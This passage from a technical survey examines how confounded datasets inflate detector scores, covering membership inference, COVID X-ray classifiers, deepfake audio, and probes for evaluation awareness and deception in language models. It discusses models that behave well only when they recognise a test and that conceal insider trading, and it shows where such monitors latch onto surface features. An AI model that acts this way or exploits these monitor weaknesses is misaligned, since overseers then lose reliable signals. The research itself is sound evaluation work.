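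*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also finds that the shortcut's contribution to the output settles much faster than the correct feature's, and proves a version of this for networks in a simplified, nearly linear regime. Other work disputes how general this preference is. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours correct features. This seems to contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, who trained on batches, but their theorem requires batches so large that they have little randomness. The experiments by Shah and colleagues are harder to reconcile with it, because they searched over batch sizes in the test with the 95% feature and the networks still relied on it.

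The choice of optimiser may also affect how strongly training favours simple solutions. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared plain gradient descent with Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight. On artificial clusters of points where a curved boundary was best, gradient descent found a straight one, while Adam found a curved one close to the optimum. Adam also generalised better on datasets with misleading correlations. Using Adam doesn't help with an artefact that separates the classes perfectly, because training doesn't penalise a detector for relying on the artefact, even if it also uses richer features.

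Recent definitions do not fully cover these results. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if, during training, it carries information about the target that the core features lack, but carries none when the model is in use. This definition excludes the shortcut in the experiment by Puli and colleagues, which added nothing to the perfect feature, even though the model relied on it and the harm is the same.

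### Detectors fitted only to clean data

The gradient argument requires bad samples in the training data, so it doesn't apply to a detector fitted only to clean data. An artefact found only in the bad test samples can still raise such a detector's score, and a common method, the Mahalanobis distance, can magnify the effect. This distance measures how far a sample lies from the average clean sample, relative to how much clean samples vary in each direction. It therefore gives a very large weight to any direction in which clean samples hardly vary.

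Suppose the detector takes two independent, normally distributed measurements. One reflects the behaviour and has a standard deviation of 1 in clean samples. The other reflects the pipeline and has a standard deviation of 0.1, because every clean sample came from the same machine. Bad samples have the same spread but are higher by 1 on both, which is 1 standard deviation on the first and 10 on the second. For two such measurements, the AUC has an exact formula:

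$$\text{AUC}=1-\tfrac12 e^{-\lambda/4}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the squared length of the shift, measured in standard deviations. With the artefact, $\lambda=1^2+10^2=101$ and the AUC is 1.000. If the bad samples come from the same machine as the clean ones, $\lambda=1$ and the same detector's AUC is 0.61. The more uniform the clean samples are, the more strongly the detector reacts to a change of pipeline.

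A clean-only detector can also rely on the wrong features because of its own design. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* examined three kinds of detector on photographs of industrial products and on altered handwritten digits. One estimated the density of clean images, another reconstructed each image and measured the error, and a third measured distances in the features of a neural network. The study compared the pixels behind each detector's decisions with the annotations, then subtracted the similarity between the two from the AUC to get a "Clever Hans score".

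The neural-network detector had an AUC of 0.964 on toothbrushes and a Clever Hans score of 0.76, so the similarity was only about 0.20. On bottles, the reconstruction detector had an AUC of 0.95 but largely ignored a big contamination in the middle and reacted to fine details near the edge. The study attributes such errors mainly to the detectors' structure. For instance, a density estimate on images with very many pixels measures little more than the distance from the average clean image, so wood grain can affect the score more than a small hole does.

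However, the score probably exaggerates the problem, because it uses cosine similarity, which is lower when a detector relies on only part of a defect. A detector that relied equally on a tenth of the defective pixels, and on nothing else, would have a similarity of $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$. With an AUC of 1, its Clever Hans score would be 0.68, even though it used only legitimate signs of the defect.

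Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues provide stronger evidence in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), because they changed the data and measured what happened. A detector based on distances to clean photographs relied partly on fine-grained noise in the background. When they switched to a better program for shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such noise, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1-score, averaged over five product types, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The F1-score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring all images before analysis removed most of the loss.

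Part of the drop may come from the threshold, since the smoother images had lower anomaly scores overall. Even so, the original test could not have revealed the weakness, because its clean and defective photographs had all been shrunk with the same program. Matching the two classes protects a test against confounding, but a detector can still depend on a property that both classes share and that later changes.

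### "Alice" and "Bob"

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the clean-only approach to a language model's internal activity. A detector is fitted to the model's normal activity and flags inputs that produce something different. In December 2023, the research group EleutherAI published a test of this method on "quirky" models. The team fine-tuned these models to answer as accurately as they could when the prompt named Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it named Bob. They trained the detectors on easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish Alice prompts from Bob prompts on harder questions. The detectors reached an average AUC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on the datasets where the quirk was strong.

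EleutherAI later acknowledged that a detector could solve this task perfectly by checking whether "Alice" or "Bob" was in the prompt. The name triggers the quirk, but it would be in the prompt even if the model had never learned the quirk. It therefore counts as an artefact for a detector meant to recognise an unreliable way of answering.

For a harder version, the team used 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The detectors learned from four Alice-like names and were tested on twelve new names of each kind. The best average AUC was 0.87 for detectors fitted only to clean data and 0.94 for detectors that could also analyse the unlabelled test samples as a group. The best methods were nearly perfect on most datasets, but no method was consistently good on science questions or on judging the sentiment of a text.

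The detection method also changed between the 0.95 and 0.87 results, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared the two versions using one method, the Mahalanobis distance on the activations of Mistral 7B. Except on modular addition, the extra names never improved detection, and in many cases they made it much worse. On the harder version, this method averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B.

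Johnston and colleagues think the drop supports their suspicion that the original detectors used the names. That is plausible, but a quirk tied to 32 names may also be harder for a model to learn, which would leave less to detect. They found that poor detection on Llama generally went with a weak quirk. The harder version is also still confounded, because every bad prompt has a Bob-like name and every clean one has an Alice-like name. A model that has learned the quirk must represent the two groups of names differently somewhere in its activations.

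Cases where the model failed to learn the quirk offer a partial check, because any detection success there must come from something else. Mistral did not properly learn the quirk on modular addition, yet detection scores averaged 0.878, so something other than the quirk probably helped. Llama did not learn it on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, and scores averaged 0.524, close to guessing, so the names alone were evidently not enough there.

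### A learned shortcut or a flattering test

Confounding can thus produce a misleading score through the training data or through the test data, and the two faults call for different repairs.

| | Learned shortcut | Flattering test set |
|---|---|---|
| Where confounding does the damage | Training data | Test data |
| Detectors at risk | Those trained on both classes | Any, including clean-only ones |
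| State of the detector | It relies on the artefact and may ignore the behaviour | It may work as designed |
| Effect of a matched test set | The score can fall to chance | The score falls to the detector's real ability |
| Repair | New training data and a new test set | A new test set |

A supervised detector is often both trained and tested on confounded data, because builders usually split one dataset into training and test parts. A low score on a matched test set then doesn't show that the behaviour is undetectable, since the detector may never have learned to use the evidence. Only retraining on matched data can show whether it can learn to. For a detector trained only on clean data, a low matched score is a fairer measure of its ability, though a better detector might still exist.

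Test sets can also make a sound detector look bad. In the quirky science dataset, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions. Normal test samples were therefore unusual themselves, which may help explain why detection scores for Mistral on that dataset averaged 0.524.

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, found a related problem in a common kind of benchmark, which treats one class of an image collection as the anomaly and the rest as normal. The score depended heavily on which class the benchmark's designer chose as the anomaly. They applied three standard detection methods to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using each class as the anomaly in turn. In 43% of cases the AUC was below 0.5, meaning that the "anomalies" tended to be scored as more normal than the normal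 images. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures whose classes overlap less, this happened in 3% of cases.

The two faults are harder to tell apart when a builder uses bad samples to adjust a detector that is nominally fitted to clean data. For example, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* tunes one setting of its neural-network detector to maximise the AUC on a validation set that contains some anomalies. If such a set is confounded, the tuning will favour the setting that responds best to the artefact, and the detector will acquire a shortcut without training on any bad samples. Choosing the best layer of a language model by its test score carries the same risk.

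## Artefacts of collection: text, images and audio gathered from different sources

When real samples exist, dataset builders often collect the two classes separately, so each class has its own dates, sources, file formats and filters. The best-documented example is membership inference against language models, where texts from the training data (members) correspond to the bad samples and other texts (non-members) to the clean ones.

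A text is a member if the model was trained on it, and training does not change the text. If members and non-members come from the same distribution, a classifier that never uses the model can only guess. Researchers call such a classifier a blind attack. If it does better than guessing, the texts themselves must differ between the two classes. It serves as a blind baseline, which a later section extends to other detectors.

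With smaller models, researchers avoid the problem by choosing at random which records go into training. Training a large language model for such a test is usually too expensive, so they take a released model and assemble sets of members and non-members afterwards. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in *SoK*, a survey and audit of this research. Members come from a public source that the model probably trained on, and non-members come from the same source but are dated after the model's training cutoff. Two teams, one including Meeus, started the practice, and at least ten later attacks relied on their datasets or similar ones.

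### Texts from before and after a cut-off date

Three simple blind methods were enough to beat the best published attacks on eight datasets. The first looks for dates in the text and applies a threshold. The second is a bag-of-words classifier, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. The third is a greedy search for rare words or strings. It ranks them by how much more often they occur in members than in non-members, and adds them to a list until 1% of non-members would be flagged as members. The second and third methods are trained on one part of each dataset and tested on another.

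| Dataset | Measure | Blind attack | Best membership inference attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia excerpts) | TPR at 5% FPR | 94.7% | 43.2% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.914 | 0.880 |
| Project Gutenberg (whole books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 55.1% | 18.8% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 8.9% | 2.5% |

In WikiMIA, the plainest case, the members are Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from 2023 onwards. Meeus and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier on excerpts of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and got an AUC of 0.994. The most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023".

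Topics also change over time, so deleting the years would not fix this. ArXivMIA, a dataset of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, contains few dates, but the same classifier still got an AUC of 0.596 on it, helped by words such as "training" and "github", which became more common in recent papers.

A shorter time gap between the two classes helps more. Meeus and colleagues compared papers from February 2023, the last month in the training data of the model OpenLLaMA, with papers from March. Their classifier's AUC was 0.534 (standard deviation 0.027), compared with 0.69 on an earlier set of papers with a longer gap.

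An AUC of 0.534 is hard to tell from guessing, but it could still hide a useful artefact. Suppose that a share $s$ of the members contains some string that no non-member contains, and that the remaining texts are indistinguishable. The AUC is then

$$s\cdot 1+(1-s)\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12+\tfrac{s}{2}$$

so an AUC of 0.534 would allow a blind attack to catch 6.8% of members without a single false alarm. A month is long enough to produce such strings. Papers may carry the date on which their authors finished them, for example, or the template of a conference whose deadline fell in that month. This helps explain why narrowing the gap to one month did not stop blind attacks from working. It also means that a bag-of-words AUC near 0.5 is weak reassurance for anyone who reports the TPR at a low FPR.

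### Matching on the wrong date

Because language changes over time, the Gutenberg dataset includes only books first published between 1850 and 1910, in both classes. But the members were added to Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books, before February 2019, and the non-members later. In between, the library changed the standard text it adds to each file. For instance, the ending of one link changed from ".htm" to ".html". A blind attack that used only the first 1,000 characters of each file identified 55.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

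When Meeus and colleagues removed the first and last tenth of every book, their classifier's AUC fell from 0.997 (their text gives 0.97) to 0.889. The classifier then relied partly on old spellings such as "mediæval" and dated racial terms, which were more common in the books that the library had added earlier. Another blind attack ignored the formatting and used only the text of the books. It caught 16.6% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%, almost as many as the 18.8% caught by the best attack that used the model.

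On BookMIA, a bag-of-words classifier might do well by recognising an author's vocabulary if the same author appears in both the training and test portions. When each author was confined to one portion, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803. The best membership inference attack scored higher, at 0.880, so it may have picked up some real evidence of membership. But the classifier's score is only a lower limit on what artefacts can contribute, and the 0.077 difference could just as well come from artefacts that word counts don't capture, such as word order.

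LAION-MI shows why filtering data after collection is unreliable. The captions of its member images were mainly in English originally, while a translation model produced the English captions of the non-members. The builders filtered the data to make the two classes more alike, but some characters were outside the translation model's vocabulary. One of these, the non-breaking space, looks like an ordinary space and appeared in 0.30% of member captions and in no non-member captions.

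A mark this rare hardly affects an overall comparison of the two classes, so a filter that makes them similar on average can easily leave it in place. An attacker can still benefit from combining many such marks. Using strings of up to five characters, the greedy search caught 8.9% of members at a 1% false alarm rate. That would be a poor detector in most settings, but it was more than three times as good as the best attack on the dataset.

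### Filtering only one class

Even a random split can become confounded if someone later cleans only one side of it. The Pile, a large public text collection, is randomly divided into training and test sets, so its test texts can serve as non-members for models trained on it. Meeus and colleagues' classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55 on the seven parts of the collection they examined.

The random split has a different weakness, because much of the text occurs on both sides. Among files from the code-sharing site GitHub, 76.9% of the seven-word sequences in non-members also appeared in the training data, so a model may already have seen most of a "non-member". The MIMIR benchmark therefore excludes non-members that overlap too much with the training data, using either a lenient or a strict version of this filter.

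| Part of the Pile | Blind AUC, random split | Blind AUC, lenient filter | Blind AUC, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.580 |
| arXiv papers | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.730 |
| PubMed papers | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.783 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.799 |
| GitHub | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.860 |

The strict filter removed every non-member that shared more than 20% of its seven-word sequences with the training data. This excluded ordinary text full of stock phrases, so the remaining non-members are unusual. The members were not filtered and still include ordinary text. Being unusual therefore became an artefact of the non-member class, even though all the texts came from the same source.

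Removing duplicates can do the same on a smaller scale. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of two copies of a rare document. The builder deletes one copy if both land in the training part, but keeps both if they land in the test part, because the builder compares test documents only with the training data. They recommend removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it, which only its builders can do.

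### What remains of the attacks on cleaner data

On better splits, most of the apparent success disappears. Meeus and colleagues ran eleven attacks on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using the lenient version of MIMIR and excluding GitHub. The attacks had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54, and the researchers judged that none did significantly better than guessing. One attack, which compares the model's error on a text with a second model's error, scored slightly above 0.5 on all six remaining parts, so a faint signal may exist.

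Wang and colleagues found a way to get clean splits from already trained models. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, along with the shuffled order of the training data. Texts used before a checkpoint are members for that copy, and later texts are non-members. Since only the shuffle determined which came first, both classes have the same distribution. Blind attacks on such a split of the Pile scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks on five Pythia models scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5. However, with a standard error of about 0.013, the experiment could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52.

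Despite these results, models can retain some trace of their training texts. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, each on a random half of a fixed dataset. Each text was a member for some models and a non-member for others, so nothing about the text could reveal the label. Their attack used 128 such models to compare how models trained with and without a text respond to it. Against models trained for the usual single pass through the data, its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on model size.

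The signal also grew, as it should, when a model saw the same text more often. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model once on a full dataset and another twice on half of it, so that both processed the same amount of text. The AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. Meeus and colleagues saw a similar trend with artificial sequences that Meeus and others had planted in a model's training data for an earlier study. The non-members came from the same generator as the planted sequences. The best attack had an AUC of about 0.70 on sequences repeated 1,000 times and 0.54 on those repeated ten times. An artefact of the generator would not explain this difference.

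Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, instead matched members to non-members after the fact, using OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. They matched length and word frequencies for every type of text, and quality or dates where these applied. A bag-of-words classifier scored within 0.02 of 0.5 on every type. The best of 15 attacks that need no labelled examples reached an average AUC of 0.68. It was one of the simplest, comparing the model's error on a text with how well the text compresses.

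The near-chance blind score is weaker evidence of a good match than it looks. Shi and colleagues searched for the set of members whose overall word frequencies came closest to those of the non-members, then tested the match with a classifier that also uses word frequencies. A method sensitive to word order or layout would have been a more independent check. The results behind the 0.68 average also vary widely by type of text. The more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on specially written mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else.

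In their most useful experiment for studying confounding, Shi and colleagues kept the non-members but replaced the matched members with a random draw, matching only number and length. AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, some rising and others falling. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of an attack based on the model's error rose by 0.29, while that of the compression attack fell by 0.31.

Performance can drop because these attacks apply a fixed rule and do not learn from labels. Most of them rate a text as more likely to be a member when the model predicts it well. If the members are harder to predict for unrelated reasons, the attack ranks them below non-members. Confounded data can therefore make a sound method look useless or reverse the ranking of two methods.

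### Chest X-rays from separate hospitals

The same fault appeared in 2020, when researchers rushed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of dataset behind several early detectors. Their version had 408 positive images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the label perfectly.

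A neural network trained on this dataset did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but it lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from its own dataset and badly on images from other sources. The Spanish negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups dated from different periods. The dataset had seemed safer because all its images came from one region.

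To find out what the network was using, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. Radiographers place a small letter on an X-ray to show the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. In one pair of images, swapping the letters multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by about a million and divided those for the positive patient by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had an effect that large. To check whether the disease was just harder to see in the Spanish cases, they counted only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of it, but the gap remained.

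DeGrave and colleagues warn that a test at a new hospital can still overstate how well a network detects COVID-19. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at other hospitals, where either might correlate with the disease. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from the disease. They measured the half of the performance that was lost, but inferred how much of the remaining half came from artefacts, because they showed that such features can carry over but did not measure how much each contributed.

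Later work looked for artefacts in the datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each respond to one property of an image. It found differences in sharpness and contrast between the classes in COVIDx, a popular open dataset, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. One of those three, BIMCV, comes from the project that supplied the positive images for the Spanish dataset above. A collection can therefore pass a check on its own and still produce confounded data when combined with another. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models. Researchers working with audio recordings of COVID-19 patients tried matching the participants, as a later section describes.

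### Silence at the start of a recording

The silence at the start and end of a recording can also be an artefact. In ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset for detecting synthetic speech, real recordings usually start and end with longer silences than fake ones, because developers often trim silence from the data they use to train speech generators. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) gave a small network only the length of each recording's opening silence. Its equal error rate was 15.1%, meaning that at the threshold where it misclassified equal shares of real and fake recordings, it got 15.1% of each wrong. Guessing gives 50%.

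Full detectors also depended on the silence. When Müller and colleagues trained a detector on the original recordings and trimmed only the test recordings, its error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. Training on trimmed recordings didn't solve the problem. The error rate of RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 edition of the challenge, rose from 3.6% with silence to 15.5% without it.

Trimming the silence had a much smaller effect on fakes from familiar generators. One detector's error rate rose only from 0.15% to 0.68% on the development set, whose fakes come from the same generators as the training data. It rose from 7.5% to 26.3% on the final test set, whose fakes come mostly from other generators. The detector had evidently learned other signs of the familiar generators, but it relied heavily on silence to detect fakes from the rest. Testing on unfamiliar generators, which is usually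 considered strict, did not expose this reliance because all the generators shared the artefact.

These figures may overstate the role of silence length, because trimming also removes the faint background noise in recorded silence. A speech generator may fail to imitate that noise, which would make it legitimate evidence. Müller and colleagues accept silence in such datasets as long as its length is similar in both classes. The problem persisted after the 2019 edition, as their single-number network still had error rates of 19.9% and 17.4% on two sets of recordings from the 2021 challenge.

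### File format and image size

Datasets of real and AI-generated images often store the two kinds of image differently. Real photographs from the web are usually JPEGs, a format that discards some detail and leaves faint traces of compression, while dataset builders tend to save generated images as PNGs, which lose no detail. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found some version of this difference in all six datasets they compared, then looked more closely at detectors trained on one of them, GenImage.

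The detectors began to accept generated images as real once the images were compressed. Compression might have caused this by destroying genuine traces of the generator, so a second test used real photographs that had never been compressed and had no such traces. Compressing these photographs also made a detector more likely to classify them as real. It correctly recognised 80.5% of them before compression, 94.8% after light JPEG compression, and all of them after heavy compression.

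Image size was a second artefact, because each generator in GenImage produces images of one fixed size while the real photographs vary. Detectors made more mistakes on real photographs close in size to the generated images they had trained on. Removing both artefacts from the training data raised accuracy on images from generators absent from that data by more than 11 percentage points for two kinds of network. The artefacts had inflated the score and also kept the networks from learning traces that different generators share.

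Later papers on image detection adjusted their tests. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) presents a detector built on a model of real images. As with other clean-only detectors, a difference in format could still inflate its test score, so the paper reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed real photographs. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses one test set in which both classes are uncompressed and another in which both have about the same JPEG quality. It also tests on images generated from automatic descriptions of real photographs, so that a detector can't separate the classes by subject matter.

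## Artefacts of prompting: probes that read the format or the instruction

Researchers who study a language model's behaviour can often produce both classes of samples by prompting instead of collecting them. They write some prompts that should bring out the behaviour and some that shouldn't, and run the same model on all of them. This avoids the artefacts that come from separate hospitals or websites, but the prompts can introduce their own. Prompts that differ in the intended property usually also differ in layout, length, topic or wording. A model's activations reflect all of these, so a probe can use any of them to separate the two sets.

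### Evaluation or multiple choice

Research on evaluation awareness examines whether a model can tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results don't show how it behaves in ordinary use. A model may not mention that it has recognised a test, so several groups have looked for signs of this in its activations. They usually train a probe to separate benchmark questions (evaluation) from messages people have sent to a chatbot (deployment). But benchmark questions tend to have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, and chat messages rarely do.

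In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used four sets of prompts to vary context (evaluation or deployment) separately from format (benchmark or casual). The evaluation prompts in benchmark format were questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, science and arithmetic. The deployment prompts in casual format were messages from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT messages as test questions to produce deployment prompts in benchmark format. The evaluation prompts in casual format were the first turn of each dialogue in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

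The chat messages originally had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions. Devbunova sampled the chat messages to match the benchmark questions' distribution of lengths, which left 1,076 prompts in each of these two sets. The other two sets were not matched for length. The rewritten messages are slightly longer than the benchmark questions, and the MuTual lines are shorter.

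Devbunova then trained logistic-regression probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. One probe was trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and chat messages, and another on all four sets. The table shows the share of each set that the layer-24 probes classified as evaluation. Other layers gave similar results.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Usual contrast | All four sets |
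|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual, first turn | evaluation | casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT | deployment | casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT, rewritten | deployment | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe classified prompts by format in all four sets. Its training prompts were matched for length, so length can't explain how it separated them. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote the chat messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout, and the probe classified almost none of these as evaluation, so neither formal language nor DeepSeek's authorship alone explains the 94.5%.

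The rewriting introduced another artefact, which at first hid part of the effect. Some rewritten questions contained an "Answer:" field or a ready-made answer, and the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed these leaks, it classified 94–95% as evaluation.

The labels record where a prompt came from, which may differ from how the model represents it. A chat message rewritten as a four-option question looks like a test, and if the model represents it as one, the error is in the label rather than the probe. The experiment can't rule this out, but it does show that a high score on the usual contrast is no evidence that a probe detects anything beyond the format.

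### What the repaired probe may have learned

Training on all four sets seems to have solved the problem. Format no longer predicts the label in the combined data, and the new probe classified nearly all the test prompts correctly. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation.

The source of each prompt still matches its label without exception. Every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT, though DeepSeek-V3 rewrote some of them, and no evaluation prompt does. Devbunova held out a random 20% of the prompts for testing, so the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. A probe that had learned to recognise MuTual's dialogue and DeepSeek's style of writing test questions could therefore have got the same results, a possibility the study does not test.

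Two details make this reading plausible. First, the probe classified all the first turns from MuTual as evaluation. MuTual tests models by asking them to choose how a conversation continues, but the first turn alone doesn't include that task, and it is hard to see how a model could tell from a single line of dialogue that it was being tested. Second, the same probe classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although both are collections of harmful requests made for testing models. This isn't decisive, since a real user could send the same requests, but it is what one would expect if the probe had learned to recognise particular sources.

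An experiment with new sources would settle the matter. One could take evaluation prompts from a benchmark and deployment prompts from a chat collection that the probe has never seen, and have the same model rewrite both in both formats. If the probe still separated them, it would have learned something about context. If its score fell to chance, it had probably learned the sources. (A later section covers leave-one-source-out testing, the general form of this check.)

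### The wording of the contrast

Some studies avoid the difference in format during training by building the probe from matched prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations within the pairs gives the probe's direction, and a prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. In all six models, this score separated evaluation from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7 at the model's best layer.

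But the test prompts were not matched. The deployment prompts were real conversations from WildChat, and the evaluation prompts came from MASK, an honesty benchmark. Heidari and colleagues report that a random-probe control supports their result. This is evidence that the direction isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't show which of the many differences between WildChat and MASK the direction responds to.

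*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined how much of such a score could come from surface differences, using another widely used test set of 400 prompts labelled "testing" or "deployment". The testing prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A bag-of-words classifier separated held-out prompts with an AUC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choice" in one class and "write" in the other. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.595.

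Noël then measured how well a meaningless direction would do. Studies in this area often report the AUC's largest distance from 0.5, above or below, at any layer. With dozens of layers, even a direction that carries no information about evaluation will usually get some distance from 0.5. Noël took a published set of 204 contrasting pairs and randomly swapped the labels within them, which removes the meaning but nothing else. The resulting directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published distances, depending on the model and prompt layout. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published distance was 0.190, while meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other.

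The wording of prompts can also determine what a study concludes about different models. Noël paired each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of announcing ordinary use, which gave 36 contrasts around identical task texts. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, evaluation awareness appeared to increase with model size in 21 of the contrasts and to decrease in the other 15. The correlations ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. Two earlier studies had disagreed about the direction of this trend, and both results fall within that range.

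A correlation across four models is normally weak evidence, but the slope for a given wording was largely the same when Noël recomputed it on separate halves of the test prompts, with a reliability of 0.87. The wording also had a large effect on the directions themselves. Two directions from the same wording but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. More test prompts would therefore do little to make models comparable. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine or ten wordings, and possibly many more.

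### Honest and deceptive instructions

Deception probes are often trained on contrasting instructions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) developed the best-known version, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. An instruction tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's answer in both cases, then train a probe on the activations over that answer to recognise which instruction came before it. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn whether the statement is true.

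The two classes are closely matched, since the answers are word for word the same. But this also means the model never decides to lie in the training data. The classes differ only in the instruction, so the probe may learn any effect of reading it, such as an intention to deceive, the idea of deception as a topic, or the playing of a dubious character.

The strongest evidence that the probe learns more than the instruction is its performance in other scenarios, such as concealing insider trading, for which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes the deception in these scenarios as spontaneous, so a probe that responded only to the words of an instruction could not have detected it. However, a probe that responded to deception as a topic might have detected it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged,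 as quoted in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), that their probe depends partly on whether the scenario is related to deception. Natarajan and colleagues also found that the probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. They then calculated how much of the variation in the probes' AUC each factor explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

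| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

They conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent, because the facts being stated hardly matter. But a probe that had learned only to recognise the instruction would produce the same pattern. The percentages also depend on how widely each factor varied. For instance, the instructions ranged from white lies to forgery, while the layers on Gemma were only 20, 25 and 31.

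With the default instructions, the probe's AUC on Gemma averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets. It was 0.984 on the easiest dataset and 0.374 on a part of MASK where the model is under pressure to deny facts it has learned. In one example, the probe flags the model's answer as deceptive when the model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

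Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUC on that part of MASK from 0.374 to 0.697. But reversing the default probe's scores would already give 0.626, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. Natarajan and colleagues also picked the best of 16 deception-specific probes after seeing the results, though they usually arrived at the same probe when they chose it on half of the data and tested it on the other half.

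### Alarms on truthful answers

A more direct test looks at cases where the model was instructed to deceive but answered truthfully. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) had Gemma 3 models answer 1,000 factual questions under an honest and a deceptive instruction. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct. The probe did not distinguish these answers from actual lies. On the 4-billion-parameter model, its AUC was 0.998 for the lies and 0.999 for the correct answers. On the 27-billion-parameter model, it was 1.000 and 0.998.

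A formula from Jayabahu helps to show how much this reveals. Let $d_h$ be the share of false answers under the honest instruction and $d_d$ the share under the deceptive one. With equal numbers of each, the instruction and the truth of the answer give the same label in a share

$$\gamma=\tfrac12\left[(1-d_h)+d_d\right]$$

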